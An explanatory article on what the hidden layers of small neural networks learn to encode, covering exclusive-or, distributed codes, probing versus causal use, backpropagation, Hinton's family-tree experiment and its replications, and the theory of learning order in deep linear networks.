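# What the hidden layers of small neural networks learn to encode

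## What a hidden layer is and what it means for it to encode something

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Its builders supply examples with the correct answers rather than writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those answers. Many networks are classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. For instance, a classifier might label a sonar echo "rock" or "cylinder".

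A network's hidden layers are the one or more layers of units between its input and its output. The training examples specify the inputs and the correct outputs, but not what the hidden units should respond to. These units often learn to track properties that no one specified. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network on two family trees, and one of its hidden units came to track a person's generation, although neither the input nor the output marked generations. Researchers say that such a unit "encodes" generation, but they can mean several quite different things by that word.

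### Units, weights and layers

A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products plus one more number, its bias. In symbols, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Increasing an input raises z if its weight is positive and lowers z if its weight is negative. The unit then applies a fixed function to z and outputs the result, called its activation.

Two such functions cover most of the networks in the literature. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z = 0. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into 0. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, and the sigmoid of that is 0.70. A ReLU would simply pass on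 0.87. For working by hand there is a cruder choice, the threshold unit, which outputs 1 when its weighted inputs exceed a threshold and 0 otherwise. (A threshold is just a bias with the sign reversed.)

All units in a layer receive the same inputs, but each has its own weights. The input layer only holds the input. The hidden layer turns it into a new list of numbers, one per hidden unit, called the activation pattern for that input. The output layer takes in the activation pattern and usually has one unit per output category. The category with the highest output is the network's answer. The hidden units must apply a nonlinear function, one whose graph isn't a straight line, such as the sigmoid or the ReLU. Otherwise the network could compute nothing more than one with no hidden layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

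*Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook section by Poole and Mackworth, describes a typical network that classifies images of handwritten digits. It has 784 input units, one per pixel, 512 hidden ReLU units, and 10 output units. The network was trained on 60,000 images and tested on 10,000 images not used in training. It classified 98.4% of the training images and 97.0% of the test images correctly. The test score is the relevant measure of what the network has learned, because a network could in principle score well on the training images by storing them.

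### Detectors made by hand and detectors left to training

Networks had units between input and output before they had true hidden units. The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed around 1960, had intermediate "feature analysers", but a person fixed their input connections by hand, and learning changed only the weights after them. Rumelhart and colleagues do not count these analysers as true hidden units because they do not learn which features to respond to.

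Text classification used the same division of labour for decades. A person decided which properties of a sentence might matter, and a simple statistical model, logistic regression, learned how much weight to give each. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the output layer of a neural classifier is exactly this model. In a network with a hidden layer, however, the output layer weighs features that the network learned in training, using backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error.

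### The exclusive-or problem

The smallest task that needs a hidden layer is exclusive-or, or XOR. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

| First input | Second input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that a single output unit, wired straight to the inputs, could do this, switching on whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is at least 0. Each row of the table then makes a demand on the weights:

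- 00 must leave the unit off, so b < 0.
- 01 must turn it on, so w₂ + b ≥ 0.
- 10 must turn it on, so w₁ + b ≥ 0.
- 11 must leave it off, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. The last condition requires it to be negative, so no weights satisfy all the conditions. A sigmoid does not help, because its output crosses 0.5 exactly where the weighted sum crosses 0. A second output unit does not help either, because comparing two weighted sums is the same as checking the sign of their difference, which is also a weighted sum.

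The course notes *The XOR Problem* show the same fact geometrically, with the four inputs as the corners of a square. A single unit divides the square with a straight line, but the two "on" cases sit at opposite corners, and so do the two "off" cases. The diagonals cross in the middle, so any line with both "on" corners on one side has at least one "off" corner there too. A single unit can produce 14 of the 16 possible ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four corners, all except exclusive-or and its reverse.

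In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams use similarity to explain why exclusive-or is difficult for a network without hidden units. Such a network gives similar outputs to similar inputs, and it cannot change which inputs are similar. In exclusive-or, the least similar inputs, such as 00 and 11, need the same output, while inputs that differ in only one digit, such as 01 and 11, need different outputs.

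One hidden unit is enough to fix this. It has a weight of +1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5. It keeps its direct connections from the inputs, also with weights of +1, and receives a connection from the hidden unit with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | Sum into hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum into output unit | Output |
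|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The output unit receives the hidden unit's value as a third input, so the four cases become 000, 010, 100 and 111. The last case, originally 11, differed from 01 and from 10 in one digit. It now differs from each in two, which allows a plane to separate the cases that should turn the output on from those that should not.

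A hidden layer can go further and represent different inputs identically. Jurafsky and Martin show a version with two hidden ReLU units and no direct connections. The first unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second again detects when both are on. The activation patterns are (0, 0) for 00, (1, 0) for both 01 and 10, and (2, 1) for 11. The output unit only has to subtract twice the second number from the first. When just one input is on, the hidden layer doesn't preserve which one it was, but the task doesn't require that information.

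Those weights are hand-made. When Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit on the problem, it reached a solution after 558 passes through the four cases. This solution was roughly a mirror image of the hand-made one. The hidden unit came on when *neither* input was on and then switched the output off, while the direct connections handled the case where both were on. So even here, the task does not determine whether the hidden unit encodes "both on" or "neither on".

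### Local and distributed codes

A hidden layer can mark the same items in more than one way. In a local code each item has a unit of its own. In a distributed code, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, define it, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. Take four items, a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle:

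| Item | Local code, four units | Two on/off units | Two graded units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 2, 1 |
| Red circle | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1, 2 |
| Blue square | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 1, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0, 1 |

The local code here is also a one-hot code, because exactly one unit is on at a time. The code with two on/off units is distributed for the items, because it takes both units to identify one, but local for colour, because the first unit is on for red and off for blue. The code in the last column is distributed for both the items and their properties. When its first unit outputs 1, the item could be a red circle or a blue square, so that output alone doesn't determine colour or shape. The two outputs together determine both, because they add up to 3 for red items and 1 for blue ones, and the first is larger than the second only for squares. Someone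 who looked for a "red unit" in such a layer and found none would be wrong to conclude that the layer carries no information about colour.

Distributed codes need fewer units than local codes. Ten on/off units can distinguish 1,024 items, which would take 1,024 units in a local code. In a distributed code, what the network learns about one item can also affect its response to items with overlapping patterns. Hinton and colleagues give the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the weight changes that store this fact also change the network's response to gorillas. If each species has its own unit, nothing carries over unless the designer adds another mechanism.

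A local code, however, lets the next layer group the items in any way. An output unit reading the four-unit code can pick out any of the 16 possible subsets of the items, because each item has its own weight. An output unit reading the two on/off units can pick out all but two of them. Those two are "red square or blue circle" and "red circle or blue square", the subsets from the exclusive-or problem. As before, adding a unit for a particular combination fixes this. Hinton and colleagues call this conjunctive encoding and warn that the number of units needed grows quickly, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of properties.

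### Three claims in the word "encodes"

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input, such as the colour of an object or whether a sentence contains a certain word. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that many researchers also call a part of the network a "feature", which confuses the information with the thing that carries it. Saying that a hidden layer encodes a feature may mean any of the following.

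The feature may be **decodable**, meaning that some stated method can predict it from the activation pattern. A claim of decodability has to name the method. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) defines decodability relative to a family of readouts and a permitted error, so the same layer can pass with a flexible readout and fail with a simple one. In a network that computes exclusive-or, for example, a weighted sum of the hidden layer's activations can give the answer, but a weighted sum of the two raw inputs cannot, even though those inputs fully determine it.

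The feature may be **dominant**, meaning it accounts for much of the variation between activation patterns. Lampinen and colleagues measure this as the share of the total variance in the activations explained by a linear prediction from the feature's value.

The network may also **use** a property of the input, meaning that altering the property's trace in the hidden layer changes the output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) found a range of positions across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science on whether a state must be used before it counts as a "representation". On the loosest view, any state that carries information about the input qualifies, even if nothing downstream responds to it.

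An invented network shows that a feature can be decodable without being dominant or used, and dominant without being used. The network sorts photographs of fruit into "ripe" and "unripe" and has three hidden units. The first outputs 10 if the background is bright and 0 if it is dark. The second outputs 1 for ripe fruit and 0 for unripe, and the third outputs 1 if the fruit has a stalk and 0 if not. The output unit for "ripe" has a weight of 1 from the second hidden unit, weights of 0 from the other two, and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that each property holds for half the photographs, independently of the others. All three features are then perfectly decodable. Brightness is dominant, with 98% of the variance, but it is not used, because changing the first unit from 10 to 0 does not change the answer. Ripeness accounts for only about 1% of the variance but fully determines the answer. The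 stalk feature also accounts for about 1%, and it has no effect on the answer.

The invented weights are extreme, but trained networks show milder versions of the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The harder one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is exclusive-or extended to four inputs. The networks learned to report both with perfect accuracy, so both features had to be present in the last hidden layer, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance. When the two main directions of variation were plotted, the patterns fell into two clusters sorted by the easy feature alone, so the plot did not reveal that the network also computed the harder one.

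A feature can be decodable even from a network that has not been trained. In the same study, the easy feature could be decoded with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, because the random weights preserved enough information about the input.

Probes (simple models trained to predict a feature from activation patterns) can detect information that a network doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of failure in larger networks that count objects in images. In middle layers, replacing the parts of the activation pattern belonging to the objects changed the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could predict the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

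Researchers study small networks because they can inspect every weight. They also often know the right answer in advance, as with exclusive-or, so they can check what they find in the hidden layer against it.

A network's weights can be hard to interpret even when we can see all of them. Poole and Mackworth build a network by hand for the rule "if x then y, else z", with one hidden unit for "x and y" and one for "z without x". They then train a network of the same shape. One of its hidden units computes ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74), and they remark that it is hard to explain why even such a simple network works. That seems slightly too pessimistic here, because some arithmetic shows that this unit is on except when z is on without x, the reverse of the hand-built "z without x" unit. The other hidden unit is strongly on only for "x and y". But the digit network described earlier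 has 407,050 weights and biases, too many to read one by one.

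## How error correction turns hidden units into feature detectors

Training sets the digit network's 407,050 weights and biases step by step. Most start at small random values, so the network's first answers are little better than guesses. For a weight that leads into an output unit, the right direction of adjustment is easy to find because each training example includes the correct output. The examples don't include correct values for hidden units, so the training procedure has to work out how each hidden unit's activation affects the error at the output.

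The usual method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, credits Werbos, Le Cun and Parker with discovering variants of it independently.

### Backpropagation for one hidden unit

Training needs a single measure of how wrong the network is. For an output y and a target d, Rumelhart and colleagues use half the squared difference, E = ½(y − d)², summed over all output units and training examples. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which E changes as that weight increases. If the gradient is negative, a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. Gradient descent therefore changes every weight by −ε times its gradient, where ε, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

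Take a hidden unit that receives an input x = 1 through a weight w. It passes its activation, h = 0.4, to an output unit through a weight v = 0.5. Both units use the sigmoid function. The output is 0.6 and the target is 1. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of w is the product of the effects along the path from the error back to w:

| Going back to | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the output | y − d | −0.4 |
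| the output unit's weighted sum | y(1 − y) = 0.24 | −0.096 |
| the hidden unit's activation | v = 0.5 | −0.048 |
| the hidden unit's weighted sum | h(1 − h) = 0.24 | −0.01152 |
| the weight w | x = 1 | −0.01152 |

The factors y(1 − y) and h(1 − h) are the slopes of the sigmoid at the two units' current outputs. The result is about −0.0115, so raising w by 0.01 would lower the error by about 0.000115. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises w by 0.00115. The gradient for the outgoing weight v is the −0.096 from the second row times the hidden activation, or −0.0384.

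If the hidden unit feeds several output units, each contributes a term like the −0.048 in the third row, and these terms are added together. With more hidden layers, the same steps repeat from layer to layer.

One could also find the gradients by changing each weight slightly in turn and rerunning the network to measure the change in error. For the digit network, that would take 407,050 extra runs per example. The backward pass finds all the gradients with about as much computation as one more run.

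### Outgoing weights decide what a unit learns to detect

The outgoing weight v is a factor in the gradient of w. If v were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the gradient would be +0.0115, and training would lower w instead of raising it. If v were 0, the gradient would be 0 and w would not change. So the direction a hidden unit's incoming weights move depends on how the unit currently affects the output.

With two output units, error correction can turn a hidden unit into a detector. Suppose a hidden unit in a sonar network has an activation of 0.4 and outgoing weights of 0.5 to "rock" and −0.5 to "cylinder", and both outputs are at 0.5. For an echo from a rock, the "rock" output is too low and the "cylinder" output is too high. The two contributions are 0.5 × (−0.125) and −0.5 × 0.125, which add up to −0.125. Multiplying by the hidden unit's slope of 0.24 gives −0.03, so training raises the weights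 from all inputs that are on. For an echo from a cylinder, the same calculation gives +0.03, and training lowers those weights. If an input is equally strong in both kinds of echo, the changes to its weight cancel, but if it is stronger in echoes from rocks, its weight grows. The unit therefore comes to respond to the features that distinguish rocks from cylinders. If both outgoing weights had been 0.5, the contributions would have cancelled for every echo, and training would not have made the unit respond to the difference.

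With more categories, a unit might have positive weights to some outputs and negative weights to others. It then learns to respond to what inputs in the first group of categories share and inputs in the second group lack. This property may not correspond to any single output category.

The outgoing weights also change during training. The gradient of v contains h as a factor, so if a unit responds a little more to rocks than to cylinders, training also increases its weight to "rock". The incoming and outgoing weights reinforce each other, so a slight initial difference in the unit's response can grow into a clear one.

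### Why the starting weights must be random

If two hidden units in a layer start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they have the same activation for every input and get the same gradients, so they stay identical and detect the same feature. Starting with all weights at zero causes this problem for every hidden unit in a layer. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore start with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. The weights should also be small, because the sigmoid is nearly flat when its input is far from zero. Its slope is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, and the gradient shrinks in proportion.

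Rumelhart and colleagues give a small example in which the detectors can be fully understood from their weights. The input is a row of six on/off units, and the output should be on only if the row is the same in both directions. No single input indicates whether the row is symmetrical, so the network needs hidden units, of which it has two. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the first hidden unit's weights were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. In a symmetrical row, the weights from matching positions cancel, and the unit's negative bias keeps it off. The sizes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, like the place values of binary digits, so each of the eight possible patterns in one half gives a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. The second hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetrical row turns on one of the two units, which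 switches the output off. cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026), a collection of reruns of experiments that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published between 1981 and 2022, got a ratio of 1 : 1.994 : 3.969 on the same task.

### Weight decay

In a larger network, many weights may be left over from the random start or from early training, which makes the units hard to interpret. To address this, Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update. A weight that received no error gradient would fall to about 5% of its starting size after 1,500 updates. A weight of 5 loses 0.01 per update and can only stay that large if the gradient keeps adding that amount back. So after long training, the size of a weight indicates how useful it is for reducing the error.

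Weight decay amounts to adding a penalty to the error based on the sum of the squared weights. Hinton noticed that, as a side effect, two units sometimes develop similar weights, each half as large as one unit would need. One weight of 4 adds 16 to this sum, while two weights of 2 add only 8. Two units may therefore encode the same feature because of the penalty rather than the task.

### The family-tree task

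Hinton tested whether a network could find useful features that were not apparent in its inputs. He used two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Each has two couples in the oldest generation, three couples in the middle one, and a brother and sister in the youngest. Colin and Charlotte, the English children, correspond to Alfonso and Sophia in the Italian tree.

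The network received a person and one of 12 relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew or niece) and had to name the relative. For "Colin" and "aunt", it had to name both Jennifer and Margaret. The inputs were one-hot codes, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, and the output also had one unit per person. Any two people's codes differ in exactly two units, so Colin's code is no more similar to his sister Charlotte's than to an Italian grandfather's.

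The 24 person units fed into 6 hidden units, and the 12 relationship units fed into another 6. Both groups of 6 fed into a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of 6 and then the output. All the information the network used about the first person had to pass through the 6 hidden units connected to the person units.

There are 24 × 12 = 288 possible questions, but only 104 have an answer within the trees. For example, neither tree includes Christopher's father. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) lists 52 questions per tree. Four of these, two about aunts and two about uncles, have two correct answers each. Counting those answers separately gives 112 facts, the number in some later papers.

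Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps (passes through all the training examples). He updated the weights once per sweep, adding a fraction of the previous change to each new one. This method, called momentum, speeds up learning. By the end, for every training fact, the correct output units were above 0.8 and all the others were below 0.2.

The figure of 1,500 sweeps is probably wrong. In *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy* (1992), Melz trained the network on all the facts with Hinton's settings, which took an average of about 15,000 sweeps over four runs. Hinton told Melz that the published training times were probably wrong. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) also gives about 15,000.

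### What the six person units came to encode

Because the input is one-hot, the weights from Colin's input unit change only on questions about Colin, apart from weight decay. Colin and Charlotte have the same father, mother, uncles and aunts, so four of the five questions about Colin have the same answers as the matching questions about Charlotte. Those questions tend to push the two children's weights in the same direction, so the children end up with similar activation patterns even though their input codes share no active unit.

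Hinton examined the 24 weights into each person unit and found three clear features:

- Unit 1 mainly separated the English people from the Italians, a distinction that most of the other units ignored.
- Unit 2 encoded generation. It had three levels, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation.
- Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to. (Hinton's 1989 review numbers this unit 4.)

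The network must encode more than these features. Each tree has three women in the middle generation, all with different husbands, and with only two branches, at least two of the women must share one. Other units, or finer differences in these units, must distinguish them.

None of the six units encoded the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because the task did not require it. All 12 relationship words fix the sex of the *answer*, since an aunt is female and a nephew male, and one of the six relationship units encoded only this. The first person's sex therefore adds no information. For example, Christopher and Penelope, a married couple in the oldest generation, have the same son and daughter, and the training facts include a wife only for Christopher and a husband only for Penelope. The network could give them identical activation patterns and still answer every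 question correctly, just as the exclusive-or network could merge 01 and 10. Hinton expected that a relationship like "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex.

Piercey and Dawson found something similar in a variant with six family trees. Two of their six hidden units encoded only which family the question was about, and the other four did not encode family. One of those four put all questions with a male answer into a single band of activation. The inputs already marked family, sex and generation, though, so this network did not have to learn those features.

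### How facts carry over from one tree to the other

Features like these let the network replace many separate facts with a few general rules, which Hinton calls micro-inferences. His 1989 review gives two examples: middle-aged people have old fathers, which holds in both trees, and Italians have Italian fathers. Most person units ignored nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had very similar activation patterns, and the weights used to answer a question about one also helped with the other. A network that has learned to get from a child to an aunt in the English tree can use the same weights for Alfonso, as long as it also carries "Italian" through to the output.

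This sharing was visible in the outputs. For all four facts left out of training, the network slightly activated the corresponding person in the wrong tree.

However, success on a left-out fact doesn't prove that the network used the other tree. Melz points out that a network might have learned that a person's sister is a female of about the same age. It could then identify Sophia as Alfonso's sister without using anything it learned about Colin and Charlotte.

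### Four test facts

Hinton trained and tested the network twice, starting from different random weights. It answered all four left-out facts correctly in one run and three of four in the other. He counted an answer as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it.

A network could not do this by picking names at random or by learning which people tend to appear together. In the training data, the person in each left-out question appeared with other people but never with the correct answer, so direct associations would favour the wrong names. The result is therefore good evidence that the network generalized to some extent.

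Four unseen facts are too few to show much about how well the network generalizes. A network that could answer only half of all unseen facts would still get all four right one time in 16, and at least three right about one time in three. The second run adds less evidence than four new facts would, since the change Hinton reports is to the starting weights. For comparison, Quinlan repeated the experiment 20 times with FOIL, a program that learns logical rules, and got 78 of 80 test cases right, according to the data's page at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986).

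Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, objected that Hinton's test items were unsuitable and that his experiment had no control condition to show that the network reasoned from one tree to the other. After fixing both problems, they found stronger support for Hinton's conclusion.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton acknowledge that the 1986 network generalized poorly when many facts were missing from the training data. Their method represents each person as a list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix that turns one person's list into another's. When 28 of the 112 facts were left out of training, it could generally still complete all 112.

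### Do the same features reappear?

Melz's replication suggests that weight decay helped the network generalize, as well as making its weights readable. Melz trained the network on the whole English tree and all but four facts of the Italian one, using a faster variant of backpropagation. Without weight decay, the network learned every training fact but got none of the four left-out facts right. Its person units separated the nationalities loosely, but Melz could see no clear structure within each tree, and the two trees hardly matched. The network seemed to have memorized the people one by one. With weight decay, it got three of the four right. When Melz left out 13 or 26 of the 52 Italian facts, the network got almost none of them right without weight decay, and weight decay still helped, though less.

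A network can fit the same facts with a much less orderly hidden layer, so training on this task does not automatically produce the features in Hinton's report.

Weight decay is not strictly necessary either. cybertronai trained ten networks without it, each from a different random seed. Six learned all the training facts, and the ten together averaged 1.9 correct answers on four left-out facts, with a best score of three. cybertronai describes this as matching Hinton's result, which it reports as two of four, but Hinton's two runs scored four and three. The average also includes the four networks that failed to learn all the training facts. The setup had several differences from Hinton's, including the shape of the trees and the units' activation functions. Earlier, with sigmoid hidden units, the person layer had stayed near its random starting weights, because the sigmoid's slope is at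 most 0.25, which shrinks the gradient at each layer it passes back through. Four such layers reduce the gradient to at most 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, of its original size, ignoring the effect of the weights.

Nationality reappears more reliably than any other feature. It shows up in the cybertronai network, loosely in Melz's network without weight decay, and in jerryy33's *Learning by back-propagating*, a small undated replication. It even appears in Paccanaro and Hinton's method, where one of the three numbers for each person is almost a nationality marker. This makes sense because in all 104 facts the answer has the same nationality as the person in the question, so keeping track of nationality helps on every training example.

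The evidence for generation is a little weaker. jerryy33 found units for it but calls them noisy, and cybertronai found two, one most active for the youngest generation and the other for the oldest. pkg.go.dev's *family_trees* (2023), which documents a simulation of the task, describes similar hidden patterns for people at the same level of the tree. Only cybertronai has a clear match for branch. jerryy33 does not mention branch and reports that some weights were not interpretable.

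Hinton's arrangement, with one main unit per feature, is harder to reproduce. In the cybertronai network, three units separate the nationalities and three separate the branches, with two units doing both, so the same features have a distributed code. These results come from a single seed, one of the three that scored best on the left-out facts, so they don't show how often the same features would appear across training runs.

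## Which features are learned, in what order, and when none are

The family-tree reruns suggest that a network learns a feature more reliably if it helps on more of the training examples. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out this connection exactly for a simplified kind of network. The statistics of the training data determine which distinctions the hidden layer learns and how long each one takes. The theory assumes small starting weights. With large ones, a network can fit its training data while its hidden layer hardly changes.

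### Splitting a task into modes

A deep linear network has at least one hidden layer, and its units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. The hidden layer therefore does not let the network compute anything more, but it changes how the network learns. The network's output depends on the product of the hidden layer's incoming and outgoing weights, and backpropagation changes each set of weights in proportion to the other.

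Saxe and colleagues trained such a network on four living things. It had one input unit per living thing, 16 hidden units and one output unit per property.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

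Singular value decomposition splits any such table into a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and has a singular value, s, that measures its strength.

The singular values here follow from counting shared properties. The canary shares three properties with itself, two with the salmon, and one each with the oak and the rose. The animal–plant mode counts animals as +1 and plants as −1, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. This sum is the square of the singular value s, so s = √3, or about 1.73. The mode that treats all items alike counts all four as +1, which gives 7, so s = √7, or about 2.65. The canary–salmon mode gives 3 − 2 = 1, and so does the oak–rose mode, so s = 1 for both.

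The modes add up to the original table. For the salmon, they contribute:

| Property | All items alike | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| moves | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| has roots | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| flies | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| swims | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 1 |
| has bark | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| has petals | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

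### How quickly a mode grows

Let c be the strength of a mode in the weights into the hidden layer, and d its strength in the weights out of it. The mode then appears in the network's output with strength a = cd. Gradient descent changes the two strengths at these rates:

τ dc/dt = d(s − a) and τ dd/dt = c(s − a)

Here τ is a constant that doubles if the learning rate halves. If c and d are equal, the two equations combine into one:

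τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small. It then speeds up, and it levels off as a approaches s. From a starting strength a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The time it takes to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger modes sooner. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the mode for all items reaches half its final strength at 1.92τ, the animal–plant mode at 2.82τ, and the two modes for individuals at 4.61τ. The stages barely overlap. The animal–plant mode reaches 90% of its final strength at 3.45τ, just before the individual modes reach 10% of theirs.

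The hidden layer changes in the same stages. Each mode has its own direction in the space of activation patterns, and the items spread out along that direction as the mode grows. For a while, the canary and the salmon have nearly the same activation pattern, far from the plants' patterns. The random starting weights determine how much each of the 16 units contributes to each direction, so generally no single unit represents "animal".

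This produces a temporary mistake. The first two modes both raise the "flies" output for the salmon, and only the canary–salmon mode lowers it. The output climbs to about 0.43 and then falls back to 0, although no training example showed a flying salmon. The total error falls throughout.

A network without a hidden layer learns all its modes together rather than in stages. The strength b of each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b, where s is its final value, so every mode that starts from zero reaches half strength at 0.69τ.

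The solution requires a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs (such as one-hot inputs) and starting weights small enough that c and d are about equal and the modes hardly interact. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, calls it "at the moment not clear" whether networks still learn the modes in sequence when all of them interact. Ties are a smaller problem: the two modes for individuals are equally strong, so the data would equally support a mode that sets the canary and the oak against the salmon and the rose. The theory therefore predicts when the network will tell the individuals apart, but not along which directions.

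### Broad categories before narrow ones

The theory was meant to explain an earlier simulation. In their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition*, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a nonlinear network with several layers to predict the properties of animals and plants. Its activation patterns first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Psychologists have described a similar order in children.

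To find out why, Saxe and colleagues generated artificial data by passing properties down a family tree, with a small chance that a property flips at each branch. Items that split off from each other more recently share more properties. The data's modes match the branches of the tree. The modes for broader branches have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns them first. Its activation patterns separate in much the same way as those of Rogers and McClelland's network.

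However, networks do not always learn broad categories first. If groups within the same broad category have opposite properties, the finer distinction can be the stronger mode, and the network then learns it sooner.

### What can suppress or reorder features

Weight decay can prevent the hidden layer from learning some distinctions. Decay of strength β changes the growth equation to τ da/dt = 2a(s − β − a), so any mode with s below β shrinks to zero. With β = 1.2, the network above would learn to separate animals from plants but not the canary from the salmon. This might help explain why weight decay kept Melz's family-tree network from memorizing people one by one, though that network was nonlinear.

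Noise sets another threshold. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ properties, hidden in a table of N₁ items and N₂ properties. Members have each of these properties with probability p, while every other entry in the table is 1 with the lower probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

and show that the network does not learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. Take 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, p = 0.4 and q = 0.1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network picks it up, at least in part. With 30 items and 30 properties the coherence is 0.71, and the network misses it.

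The order also depends on the training method. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that makes a weight matrix change equally fast in all directions. In a simplified version of Muon, all modes grow at the same speed, and the time each takes to finish is proportional to √s, so the weakest modes finish first. In the example above, the network would finish separating the canary from the salmon before it finished separating animals from plants.

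They then trained nonlinear networks on images of handwritten digits in which one bright pixel also gave away the answer. When the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained by gradient descent mostly followed the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. The data were identical, so the data alone do not determine which features come to matter. (With a brighter pixel, gradient descent lost its advantage, a case of the bias towards simple features.)

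### How far the linear theory carries over

In exclusive-or, the correct output is 1 in half the cases whether the first input is on or off, and the same is true of the second input. Neither input is correlated with the output, so a linear network can learn only the average answer. The theory therefore has no counterpart to the hidden unit that Rumelhart and colleagues' network developed for this task.

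*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that a network with a single output has only one linear mode, however many features the task involves, so there is no sequence of linear modes to predict. The paper's own theory covers nonlinear networks, but it describes only how they first move away from small starting weights. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot analysed the same early phase in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* and found that a single direction already outweighs all the others in the deeper layers.

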